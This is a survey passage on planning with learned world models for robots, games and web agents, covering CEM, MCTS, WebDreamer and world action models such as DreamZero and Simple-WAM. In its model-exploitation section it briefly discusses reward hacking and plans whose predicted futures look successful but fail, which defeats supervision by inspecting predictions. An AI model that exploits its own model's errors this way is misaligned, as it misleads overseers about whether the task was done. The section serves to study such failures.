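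Many current planners search with the cross-entropy method. Suppose a robot arm has to move 10 cm to the right. The planner draws random movements from a broad normal distribution, for example −8, −1, 4, 8 and 13 cm. According to the model, the 8 and 13 cm movements end closest to the goal, so the planner keeps those two. It draws the next batch from a normal distribution with their mean, 10.5 cm, and their standard deviation, 2.5 cm. After several rounds the samples cluster tightly, and the planner returns their mean. A real planner does this for every coordinate of every action in the sequence at once.

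V-JEPA 2's robot planner uses this method, and its operators specify the goal as a photograph. It looks for the actions that minimise

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁,

where z and z_g are the encoder's representations of the current image and the goal image, s is the arm's position, and P is the predicted representation after T actions. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. In one set of tests, the planner scored 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, or 8,000 predictions for every action.

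The developers compared it with Octo, a reactive policy that they trained to imitate demonstrations and that also received a goal image. They ran ten trials of each task in each of two laboratories. *V-JEPA 2* gives these average success rates:

| Task | Octo | Planning with V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
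| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The planner did much better on most tasks that involved an object. It's unclear how much of this advantage came from planning, because the two systems also use different networks and training data. The developers also did some of the planning for the pick-and-place tasks by supplying two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. It needed these intermediate goals because moving toward an object doesn't necessarily make the scene look more like the final photograph.

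Distance to a goal image can also be a poor score because it gives little weight to small objects. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a standard version that averages the squared differences over all 256 patches of the image. If a wine glass covers five patches, it takes up only 2% of the image, so a planner could accept a fallen glass in return for small improvements elsewhere. *Imagining Before Acting* (Pan, 2026) uses an estimate of the number of steps left before the goal instead of image similarity. Pan's planner takes its candidates from a policy trained by imitation and ranks them with a latent world model. It did substantially better than the same policy without planning on four sets of simulated tasks and two tasks on a real robot.

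### Searching a tree of moves

In a board game, the agent can list its moves, but deciding which ones to examine further is hard. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree in which each node is a predicted state and each branch is an action. Each simulation starts at the current state and follows branches until it reaches an action the search hasn't tried from that state. The world model predicts the resulting state, the search adds it to the tree as a new node, and a value network estimates how good it is. The search then updates the average value of every branch along the path.

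At each node, the simulation follows the branch with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average value found so far after action a, P(a) is the probability that a policy network assigns to a, N is the number of visits to the node, n(a) is the number of times the search has taken a from that node, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions that have a high P(a) but that the search has rarely tried.

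Suppose the search for the cup has made nine simulations, c is 1, and values run from 0 to 1:

| Action | Q | P | n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide straight across | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Slide around the glass | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Lift over the glass | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.80 |

The next simulation tries lifting. If the model predicts that the arm will drop the cup, an outcome with a value of 0, the average for lifting falls to 0.4 and its total to 0.56. The search then tries sliding around the glass. This method runs few simulations of poor moves, but doesn't rule out a move because of one bad result.

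MuZero uses a variation of this rule with its learned model. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the exact rules, in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best previous agent, which used no model.

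Longer search before each move helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, it kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, the gains were small and stopped at about 100 simulations. The agent played well even when it took moves directly from its policy network, without searching. The developers suggest that by the end of training, this network had learned most of what search could add.

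### Describing the result of a click

A web agent has a stronger reason to predict before acting, because it can't take back an order it has submitted. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, which uses a language model for every part of the planning loop. The language model proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change. It then judges whether the described result would complete the task (1 point), be on track (0.5) or be wrong (0), and WebDreamer averages several judgements.

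In one example, the candidates were clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. "Electronics" had the highest average, 0.8, so the agent clicked it.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer, using the language model GPT-4o, with a reactive agent on three sets of tasks. On one set, which runs on copies of websites that researchers can reset, they also tested an agent that explored by clicking for real and then going back:

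| Task set | Reactive | WebDreamer | Search with real clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | 26.0% | 37.0% | Not possible |
| Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) | 20.2% | 25.0% | Not possible |

On the classified-ads site in VisualWebArena, a task took an average of 68 seconds for the reactive agent, 184 for WebDreamer and 749 for the agent with real clicks. WebDreamer got most of the benefit of real exploration in about a quarter of the time. These success rates are low by late-2026 standards, and the gain on Mind2Web-Live is only five tasks, but the comparisons between versions are still informative.

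Gu and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from considering several actions rather than from predicting their results. They removed the predictions and asked the language model to score each action directly. This version did slightly better than the reactive agent but much worse than the full system. The quality of the predictions also mattered. When a small language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, wrote them, the agent succeeded on 17.2% of VisualWebArena tasks, no better than without planning. After the small model was trained on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, the success rate rose to 21.9%.

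WebDreamer did best when it predicted only one step ahead, and its advantage shrank at two and three steps. In longer rollouts, the language model tended to predict helpful next actions that weren't available on the page it had just described. Every option then seemed to lead toward success, so the scores no longer distinguished good first steps from bad ones.

### Planning during training instead

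An agent can also use its world model to improve a policy in advance. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) calls this background planning. The Dreamer agents are the best-known example. Dreamer starts from a situation it encountered in the real environment, lets its policy choose an action, predicts the next latent state and reward, and repeats this for a number of steps without acting in the real environment. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total reward that will follow from each imagined state. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions whose imagined results were better than the critic predicted.

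When Dreamer acts, it uses its world model only to keep track of the current state. It can respond quickly because it doesn't compare alternatives or predict what its next action will do. If someone moves the wine glass to a place it never occupied in training, the policy has to generalise, whereas a planner could use its model to predict the results of different actions in the new scene. Hamrick and colleagues note that policies can be brittle in such cases, and that planners may look too few steps ahead when rewards are rare or a game requires long-term strategy.

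*Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines search with training in imagination. It takes a robot's real attempt at a task, such as a ball toss that missed, and returns to an earlier moment in it. The robot's policy proposes different movements from that point, the video world model GE-Sim 2.0 generates what would follow, and a separate model evaluates whether each continuation succeeds. A tree search selects which moments and movements to explore further.

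Comparing the continuations shows which decision mattered. If six of eight succeed after a slow release of the ball and only one of eight after a fast release, the speed of the release probably made the difference. The policy then trains on these comparisons while the real robot keeps practising, and the robot's new recordings correct the world model.

Luo and colleagues tested this on pulling out a block, tossing a ball and playing a tabletop version of curling. Success rates were 10.7, 11.1 and 11.9 percentage points higher, respectively, than with the best competing method. Within eight hours of training on one robot, the policy beat the average human player at tossing and curling, although it started from demonstrations far below human level. The search took place only during training, so these gains don't show that the robot benefits from looking ahead while it acts.

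### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A planner picks the option with the highest predicted value. An option can rank highest because it is good or because the model overestimates its value, and overestimation matters more as the planner compares more options. Researchers call the resulting failure "model exploitation".

Suppose 100 actions are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate is biased. But the planner selects the largest, which on average is about 2.5 too high:

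| Options compared | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the winner | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

In this case the planner is overconfident but loses nothing, since all the options are equally good. It does lose when the model is less accurate about some options than others. For example, if we add a familiar action that is worth 1 and that the model scores correctly, at least one of the 100 uncertain actions, all worth 0, will almost always appear to be worth more. The planner will then pass over the best action.

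*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) relates model exploitation to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The paper proves that any case of model exploitation can be converted into a case of reward hacking, but that there is no such conversion in the other direction. It also argues that accurate prediction is necessary for efficient planning but not sufficient for safe planning.

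Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect directly in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* They compared it to a known weakness of image classifiers. A search for an image that a classifier labels "tabby cat" can produce a mosaic of coloured blocks that the classifier labels a cat with 99% confidence. Their main experiment used DINO-WM, a published latent world model, on 148 problems in which an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. The planner used the cross-entropy method, with 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round to see whether it worked.

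Success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Throughout, the model predicted that the plans were getting closer to the goal. The planner solved 122 problems at some point, but its final plans failed on 64 of them.

The failures were hard to detect from the predictions. Given one plan that would work and one that would fail, comparing their predicted distances from the goal identified the failing plan 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted final states of the failing plans also looked as realistic as those of the successful ones. This matters for supervising an agent by inspecting its predicted futures, because the search selects plans whose predicted outcomes look successful.

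The size of the problem varied across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Part of the effect came from position labels in the wall task's training data that didn't match the images. The failing plans relied on these errors, and success rose to 82% when Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected labels. But three of the seven combinations with high failure rates involved other tasks, so the labels can't be the whole explanation.

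### Remedies

One remedy is to penalise uncertainty. The designers train several models on the same records and lower an action's score when their predictions disagree:

adjusted score = average score − κ × standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose five models score one way of moving the cup at 6, 7, 6.5, 7 and 6.5, and another at 12, 3, 11, 2 and 9.5. The second has the higher average, 7.5 against 6.6. With κ = 1, subtracting the penalty for disagreement lowers the first score to about 6.2 and the second to about 3.3, so the planner chooses the first. PETS, an early system, also planned with a group of models, but it averaged over their predictions instead of subtracting a penalty. The penalty method fails when all the models make the same mistake, which is likely if the mistake is in the records.

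Another remedy is to keep rollouts short, which gives errors less time to grow. Wang, Cheng and colleagues cite MBPO, which trains a policy on short imagined rollouts for this reason. With short rollouts, however, the agent either risks missing later consequences or has to rely on v̂, which has its own errors.

Frequent replanning limits how long the agent follows a bad plan. But it can't undo a harmful first action, such as breaking a glass, and the same prediction error can mislead the next search. In one of Tian and colleagues' tests, where a simulated arm moves a cube, the planner succeeded in 64% of problems when it planned once and 70% when it replanned.

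Tian and colleagues propose checking each candidate plan with a small network trained to estimate what movement would lead from one predicted state to the next. If the estimate differs from the movement in the plan, the planner adds a penalty. In DINO-WM, each predicted step covers five small actions, and many combinations of five lead to the same place, so the network estimates only their sum.

With this check, success on the wall task after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and planning time increased by at most 3.1%. On the cube task with replanning, success rose from 70% to 81%. Because the check compares the model's predictions only with the planned actions, a prediction that is wrong about the world but consistent with the plan can still pass.

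The most thorough remedy is to collect new data where the planner or policy goes wrong, as Rollback does. Luo and colleagues point out that as a policy improves, it moves into the situations least covered by its simulator's training data. Real attempts in those situations show which predicted successes were false, but they require a robot that can fail without serious consequences.

### How much run-time planning contributes

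Hamrick and colleagues separated the uses of search in MuZero. They trained versions of the agent on eight tasks, including Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. They set the score of an untrained network at 0% and that of the full agent at 100%:

| How the agent used search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of lookahead, for learning only | 46.7% |
| Deep search to improve what the policy learned from | 68.5% |
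| Deep search to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and search when tested | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. At test time, search made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. When agents ran 625 simulations per move at test time, many more than in training, their median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal number.

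When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with an exact simulator, the median gain was only about two points. When they used a search that examined every action equally instead of following the policy's suggestions, performance fell sharply, even with the simulator. The value network was unreliable for actions the policy rarely took, and this search relied on its estimates for them. A planner can therefore choose an action because of an error in the action's score, as well as an error in the predicted outcome.

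These results come from agents that trained at length on the tasks they were tested on, which gave their policies every chance to absorb the benefits of search. Planning might matter more when the policy is new to the task. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested that situation by adding video and image models to agents that already had a policy, in this case a general-purpose vision-language model. The policy proposes several plans, a world model generates the view that each would lead to, and the agent picks a plan and replans as it goes. The tasks took place in simulated buildings, apart from four tasks with a simulated robot arm:

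| Task | No world model | Best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answer a question about the building (score out of 100) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Handle objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The right-hand column somewhat overstates the gains, because it shows the best result from many models, and the best result tends to be partly luck. Still, every model improved object identification by at least five points. The agent also used the generated views to identify the object, not just to choose actions, and some of the gain came from that. The robot arm's gain was four more successes in 200 attempts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues think contact between objects is harder to predict than how a view changes as the agent moves.

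How good the generated video looked was a poor guide to how useful it was. Wan2.1, a large video generator that takes written instructions, raised object identification to 58.3%. SVD, a model about a tenth of its size, reached 61.0% after further training on recorded actions and their results. The same training raised Wan2.1 to 62.6%. Across models, success was higher when the predicted view more closely matched the view after the action. However, Runway Gen4, a commercial generator without this training, scored highest, so a sufficiently capable general model may not need the extra training.

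*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) found the same pattern on a real two-armed robot that had to open a bin and throw away two objects. The researchers changed only the world model, keeping the candidate actions and scoring method the same. A version trained to represent the effects of actions more faithfully raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points.

More simulation also helped in Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' tests. When the agent with SVD increased its predictions from about 3 to 11 per episode, object identification rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. Tian and colleagues found that longer searches made plans worse, but their searches were much larger. Their planner in the wall task had scored 9,000 candidates by its last round and kept changing them to raise the model's scores, whereas choosing among eleven plans from a sensible policy leaves little room to exploit the model's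 errors.

When a planner compares only a few candidate actions, none may be better than the one it would have taken anyway. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied Cosmos Policy, a robot policy that generates each action together with an image of its result. They tested 17 rules for choosing among four such pairs at every decision in 24 simulated kitchen tasks. The robot succeeded in 65.9% of attempts without comparing candidates, and in 66.8% with the best rule, which used the policy's own estimate of future reward. That difference could easily be chance. Two rules that had a vision-language model rate the images gave all four candidates the same score, one at 60% of decisions and the other at 79%.

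To find out how much a perfect rule for choosing actions could raise the success rate, Yuan and colleagues returned the simulator to 48 saved moments and tried 16 candidate actions from each. Picking at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, and always picking the candidate with the best real result succeeded 79.2% of the time. Picking by the existing scores achieved little of that gain. But at 42 of the 48 moments, either all 16 candidates succeeded or all 16 failed, so even perfect foresight could not have changed the result.

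## Predicting the future scene first and deriving the action from it

A planner starts with possible actions and predicts what each would lead to. An agent can instead start by predicting the scene it should see on the way to its goal, then use inverse dynamics to find the action that leads from the present scene to the predicted one. The arm that has to carry a cup past a wine glass would generate a short video of the cup rising, passing above the glass and coming down on the far side. A second network would turn the video into motor commands. This agent doesn't compare candidate actions, so the one future it generates has to show a good way of doing the task.

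### Splitting the problem in two

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write the approach as

p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) p(a | o, l, v) dv.

Here o is the current observation, l is the instruction, such as "move the cup to the far side", v is a possible video of the next second or two, and a is a chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out as a unit. The video model gives p(v | o, l), the probability of each video. Inverse dynamics gives p(a | o, l, v), the probability of the actions given that video. The formula is the earlier one for averaging over an agent's predictions, with videos as the predictions and an integral in place of the sum.

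Suppose the video model gives a 70% chance to videos in which the cup goes over the glass and 30% to videos in which it goes around. Inverse dynamics outputs "raise the arm" as the first action 95% of the time for an "over" video and 5% of the time for an "around" video. The robot will then begin by raising the arm in 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68% of cases. Sampling one video from the model and acting on it produces each action with the right frequency, so the robot doesn't have to calculate the integral.

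The world models in the previous sections predict what follows from a given action, but p(v | o, l) contains no action. It describes how the scene would develop if somebody carried out the instruction, so the goal is already part of the prediction. Training mostly on successful demonstrations makes an ordinary world model too optimistic, but this is less of a problem here because the robot needs a video of success. However, the robot may also follow a bad video. If the video shows the glass tipping over, inverse dynamics produces the movement that tips it, whereas a planner would have given that future a low score.

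Splitting the problem lets the two parts learn from different data. The video model can learn from recordings without motor commands, such as films of people cooking, which are far more plentiful than robot data. The inverse dynamics model needs recorded commands, but they can come from other tasks, because the command that moves a gripper ten centimetres to the left is the same whether the robot is setting a table or clearing it. Predicting the video first also narrows down the action. If some demonstrators reached over a glass and others went around it, the instruction allows either movement, but the predicted video shows only one. The video doesn't fully determine the action, however, because it doesn't show grip force.

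### From whole videos to single images

*Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniPi, an early system that worked this way. Given an image and an instruction, UniPi generated a few widely spaced frames of the task, then filled in the frames between them. A small inverse-dynamics network estimated the actions from these frames. Text-to-video models of the time often changed the scene from frame to frame, so UniPi used the first image as an input for every frame it generated.

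In one test, UniPi controlled a simulated arm that had to paint a block by placing it in a bowl, then put it in a specified position. On instructions not seen in training, UniPi succeeded 60.1% of the time when the instruction named a place and 46.1% when the instruction described a spatial relation. The best scores among four other methods were 13.2% and 9.6%. To save computation, UniPi carried out each plan to the end without using new observations of the scene, so it couldn't correct a movement that went wrong.

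Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ForeAct*, replace the video with one image at a time. A vision-language model looks at the scene and names the next subtask, such as picking up a can. An image generator then produces the view that the robot's head camera should have later in that subtask. An existing robot policy, π₀, receives this image along with the real camera images and outputs the movements. The vision-language model keeps watching, and names a new subtask when the current one is complete. If s is the subtask and g the generated image, the probability of the whole sequence is

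p(s, g, a | o, l) = p(s | o, l) p(g | o, s) p(a | o, s, g).

Generating an image takes 0.33 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, fast enough to repeat while the robot works. The generator learned from about 10 million pairs of images, drawn from more than a million recorded subtasks on many kinds of robot. On 50 scenes with an unfamiliar task or setting, human judges found that 88% of its images showed a correct step toward the goal, compared with none when it had trained only on the developers' own recordings. General-purpose image editors also did poorly, and two of them added a new carrot to a plate instead of moving the existing one.

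On 11 real tasks, π₀ alone scored 46.5%, π₀ with written subtasks 57.1%, and the full system 87.4%. These scores are the share of steps completed, with deductions for unwanted actions, not the share of tasks finished. The benefit was largest where the robot had to tell objects apart. In a task with five tools, π₀ scored 20.0% when the instruction named the tool and 46.8% when it gave the tool's location. The full system scored 93.4%, while π₀ with written subtasks but no image stayed below 30%. So the image specifies which object to take and where the arm should go, in addition to breaking the task into steps.

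### World action models

World action models combine the two steps in one system. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA researchers built from an existing video generator. DreamZero starts with random noise in place of the next chunk of video frames and actions, and removes the noise from both together. The probability it learns is still a video prediction multiplied by inverse dynamics, but a single network learns both. After the robot carries out a chunk, DreamZero replaces the predicted frames in its memory with the camera's actual frames, so errors in one chunk's video don't carry over into the next.

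Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of varied recordings from a two-armed robot and tested it in new places with new objects. On the kinds of task in its training, it completed 62.2% of the work on average, against 27.4% for the best reactive policy. On ten tasks absent from its training, including ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of predicting at run time. DreamZero started from a model trained on video, while the policies it was compared with started from models trained on images and text, so part of its advantage may come from earlier training on how things move.

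DreamZero usually failed because the generated video contained a mistake, which the robot then carried out. A version with 5 billion parameters generated videos with more false details and completed 21% of the work on simple tasks, compared with 50% for the larger model under the same shortened training. The close match between video and movement suggests that the video guides the action, but DreamZero generates both at once from shared features, so a mistake in those features could spoil both without one causing the other.

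The developers also trained the video half of DreamZero on recordings without motor commands. Twelve minutes of video of people performing nine of the new tasks raised the model's average progress on them from 38.3% to 54.3%, and 20 minutes of video of another robot raised it to 55.4%. The standard errors range from 7.6 to 10.4 percentage points, so these gains are promising but uncertain.

### The cost of generating video while the robot moves

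A straightforward version of DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds on one graphics processor to produce a chunk lasting 1.6 seconds. The robot would have spent most of its time waiting, and someone could have moved the glass while it waited. Most of the delay came from running a very large network 16 times to remove the noise.

Ye and colleagues first let the robot carry out one chunk while the computer prepared the next. They then divided the work between two newer processors, reused calculations that barely changed from one step to the next, and stored numbers less precisely. These changes, along with a change in training called DreamZero-Flash, reduced the time per chunk to about 0.15 seconds.

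DreamZero-Flash removes the noise in one step instead of four. When the developers reduced the steps without retraining the model, progress on a table-clearing task fell from 83% to 52%. They then trained it to produce clean actions while the video was still mostly noise, and progress recovered to 74%. This was an early sign that the model might be able to produce good actions without finishing the video.

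*Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VA 2.0, which also predicts the next stretch of video while the robot is acting. Predicting ahead risks building on an imagined scene that no longer matches the real one. To prevent this, the model predicts how the actions already under way will change the scene in the latest camera image, then predicts the next video from the result.

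Some developers avoid the cost by generating less. *From World Models to World Action Models* describes four ways of connecting video prediction to action, which differ in how much of the future the robot computes while it acts:

| Design | What the robot computes at run time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Video first | A finished video, then the actions | UniPi |
| Joint generation | Video and actions together | DreamZero |
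| Video features | Part of the video model's calculation, but no finished video | Simple-WAM |
| Video for training only | Actions without a future video | Fast-WAM |

### The case for leaving the video out

Yuan and colleagues designed Fast-WAM to test whether predicting video helps during training or when the robot is acting. Fast-WAM combines a 5-billion-parameter video model with a smaller network that outputs actions. During training, the system learns to predict both future video and actions, but the action network receives only the features of the current image. After training, the robot can therefore act without predicting future frames.

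The researchers compared Fast-WAM with two versions that generate video at run time and one that had no training in video prediction. They used two simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin, which has about 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, and LIBERO, which has 40 tabletop tasks:

| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, no video at run time | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
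| Video first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No training in video prediction | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Generating the video made almost no difference on average, but removing the video training lowered scores by eight points on RoboTwin and four on LIBERO. The version without that training still started from a network pretrained on large amounts of ordinary video, so the comparison measures only the effect of further training on robot video.

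The results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. When the robot had to press a stapler, Fast-WAM succeeded in 93.5% of attempts, while the two versions that generated video succeeded in 51% and 53.5%. When it had to move a stapler onto a pad, Fast-WAM did worse than the others, succeeding in 70.5% of attempts compared with 83% and 87%.

Yuan and colleagues also trained a real robot to fold towels, using 60 hours of demonstrations. The version without training in video prediction succeeded in 10% of attempts and took longer than any other version. The version that generated the video first succeeded most often of the four, but Fast-WAM finished faster. It needed 190 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions, compared with 810 for the version that generated the video first. The best performer in this test was π₀.₅, a reactive policy that had already trained on a large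 amount of other robot data.

These results support the view that prediction helps mainly during training, at least when the test resembles the training data. RoboTwin includes scenes with randomised surroundings, but so do 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations. The benchmarks therefore reveal little about how Fast-WAM would cope with changes it had never encountered.

### Unfamiliar scenes and tasks

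*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (September 2026) tests exactly that. The researchers used Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings and changed only whether the action network could read the future frames:

| Test | With a run-time future | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks (LIBERO) | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed surroundings (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
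| New tasks, no data | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, seen only in video | 69.90% | 5.90% |

The result in the first row is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' findings. The second comes from a benchmark that changes LIBERO's camera position, lighting, background, object layout, image noise, instruction wording and the robot's starting position. For the last two rows, the researchers removed one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks from the training data and trained the robot's actions on the other three. For the last row, they also trained the video model on recordings of the missing tasks without the motor commands.

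The formula at the start of this section may explain the large gap in the last row. The extra recordings improve p(v | o, l), the prediction of how the scene should develop. If the action network has access to that prediction, it can turn it into movements using inverse dynamics learned from other tasks. Without access to the future frames, the robot has almost no way to use what the video model may have learned about the new task.

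The recordings showed the robot performing the same tasks it would later attempt, so the experiment tests learning from video rather than solving tasks new to the system. Without the recordings, both versions nearly always failed.

Two other groups found the same pattern. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster-WAM* that Fast-WAM succeeded in 49.14% of LIBERO-Plus trials, compared with 73.57% for their own system, which uses a representation of the future at run time. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) trained robots on DROID, a large and varied collection of real recordings, and tested them on tasks and scenes outside it. In simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of trials, compared with 96.7% for a version that generated the video first. On a real robot, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%.

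In that study, Fast-WAM sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or gave up on the right object after missing it once. The underlying video model could still generate plausible futures for the same scenes, so the system contained useful knowledge that didn't influence its actions. The gap between Fast-WAM and the version with video was much smaller on another altered version of LIBERO, where Fast-WAM averaged 44.5% or 51.3%, depending on the training method, and the version with video averaged 51.6% or 54.4%. The benefit of predicting the future at run time appears to depend heavily on how far the test differs from the training data and how varied those data are.

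### One pass over pure noise

These results show that some representation of the future helps, but they don't show that the robot needs a finished video. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* tests how much video the robot needs, using a trained model that normally removes noise from the video in ten passes. Without retraining the model, the experiment stops the video part after a chosen number of passes and lets the action part continue through all ten, reading the last set of video features.

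One pass worked nearly as well as several, even though its input had pure random noise in place of the future frames. On the ten tasks in LIBERO's "Spatial" group, the single pass beat the version without future frames at run time by 26.4 percentage points in changed surroundings, 8.2 with few demonstrations, 13.4 on new tasks without data and 89.8 on new tasks seen in video. Further passes added at most 1.8 points, and they lowered the success rate in changed surroundings.

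DreamZero lost 31 points when its developers cut its denoising passes from four to one, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the newer experiment. DreamZero removes noise from the video and the actions together, so the cut left both less refined. In the newer experiment, the actions still received all ten passes.

The researchers built Simple-WAM on this finding. It runs the video model once for each chunk, with noise in place of the future frames, and never produces a finished video. Ordinary training rarely presents the model with completely noisy frames, so Simple-WAM sees them in half of its training examples. The table compares it with the versions that have no run-time future or remove all the noise. The real-robot scores are the average share of subgoals completed:

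| Measure | No run-time future | All noise removed | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed surroundings, LIBERO-Plus | 53.8% | 67.7% | 79.5% |
| New tasks seen in video, LIBERO | 5.9% | 69.9% | 73.6% |
| New tasks seen in video, RoboTwin | 4.8% | 47.3% | 44.5% |
| Familiar tasks, real robot | 87.6% | 87.0% | 85.3% |
| Changed surroundings, real robot | 25.2% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| New task seen in video, real robot | 10.0% | 68.9% | 87.8% |
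| Time per chunk | 62.0 ms | 286.9 ms | 74.7 ms |

Simple-WAM matches or beats full video generation on most of these measures in about a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest that it does better in changed surroundings because an unusual camera angle or background can spoil a generated video but not pure noise. The result for a new task on the real robot is somewhat uncertain because it comes from 30 runs of a single task.

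The noise helps by prompting the network to work out what should come next, not merely by giving it more to process. When the researchers replaced the noise with zeros, success on new "Spatial" tasks seen in video fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. With placeholder values that the network could adjust during training, it fell to 10.6%. A video generator learns from the start to turn noise into a plausible scene, but it never learns to do so from zeros.

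### What a noisy pass implies about the future

The training formula in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* shows what the video model has to compute in that first pass. The paper does not report the following derivation.

The model learns by flow matching, which, like diffusion, mixes real frames with random noise during training. If y is the latent representation of the real future frames, ε is the noise and τ is a number between 0 and 1, the mixture is

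y^τ = (1 − τ) y + τ ε.

The network receives this mixture, the current observation o and the instruction l. Its output u should equal ε − y, the direction from the real future to the noise, and the loss is the squared difference between the two. As with the images of fallen and upright glasses, the best output under a squared loss is an average:

u* = E[ε − y | y^τ, o, l].

When τ is 1, the mixture is the noise itself. The network then knows ε exactly, but the noise says nothing about y, so the only clues to the future are the observation and the instruction. The formula becomes

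u* = ε − E[y | o, l], and therefore ε − u* = E[y | o, l].

Subtracting the ideal output from the noise thus gives the average of all possible futures. To produce that output, the network has to estimate this average even though it hasn't generated any video.

Suppose one number in the latent representation records how far to the left of the glass the cup will pass. Demonstrators passed 10 cm to the left 70% of the time and 10 cm to the right, recorded as −10, the other 30%. The average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the noise for this number is 3, the ideal output is 3 − 4 = −1, and if the noise is −2, the ideal output is −2 − 4 = −6. Subtracting the output from the noise gives 4 in both cases.

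An average future can be a poor guide when there are several good ways to do a task. None of the demonstrators passed 4 cm to the left, and a cup that did so might hit the glass. The action network chooses randomly among movements, so it could still pick one side, but the average future doesn't indicate which. If nearly all the demonstrations follow the same route, the average is close to a real future and the problem disappears.

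This might explain why the groups disagree. Kapoor and colleagues report that conditioning actions on features from independently drawn noise fits varied data such as DROID poorly. The tests of Simple-WAM used narrower sets of tasks, where the observation and instruction may largely determine how the scene should develop.

Kapoor and colleagues' own method, iWAM, also uses a single pass but predicts one particular future. They train the video network to predict the average direction along the entire path from noise to finished video. Subtracting this output from the noise gives the future that noise would generate. For each training example, they run generation backwards from the recorded future to find the matching noise, so the action network learns from features that match the actions it has to reproduce. At run time, the robot draws fresh noise, which in effect picks one possible future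 at random. On DROID, iWAM came close to the success rate of full video generation with about a sixth of the delay.

The derivation describes an ideal network, which a real one only approximates. Also, the action network reads features from inside the video model, not its final output. Those features probably contain some information about the average future, because the video model needs it to calculate its output, but the formula doesn't show which parts of that information the action network uses.

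### How much detail the actions need

Both studies suggest that a robot can choose its actions without a detailed prediction. Fast-WAM did about as well on familiar tasks without run-time prediction. Simple-WAM needs a representation of the future when the surroundings or the task are new, but that representation can be less precise than a finished video. A robot that generates a convincing video may get most of the benefit from the first pass, before there is any recognisable image.

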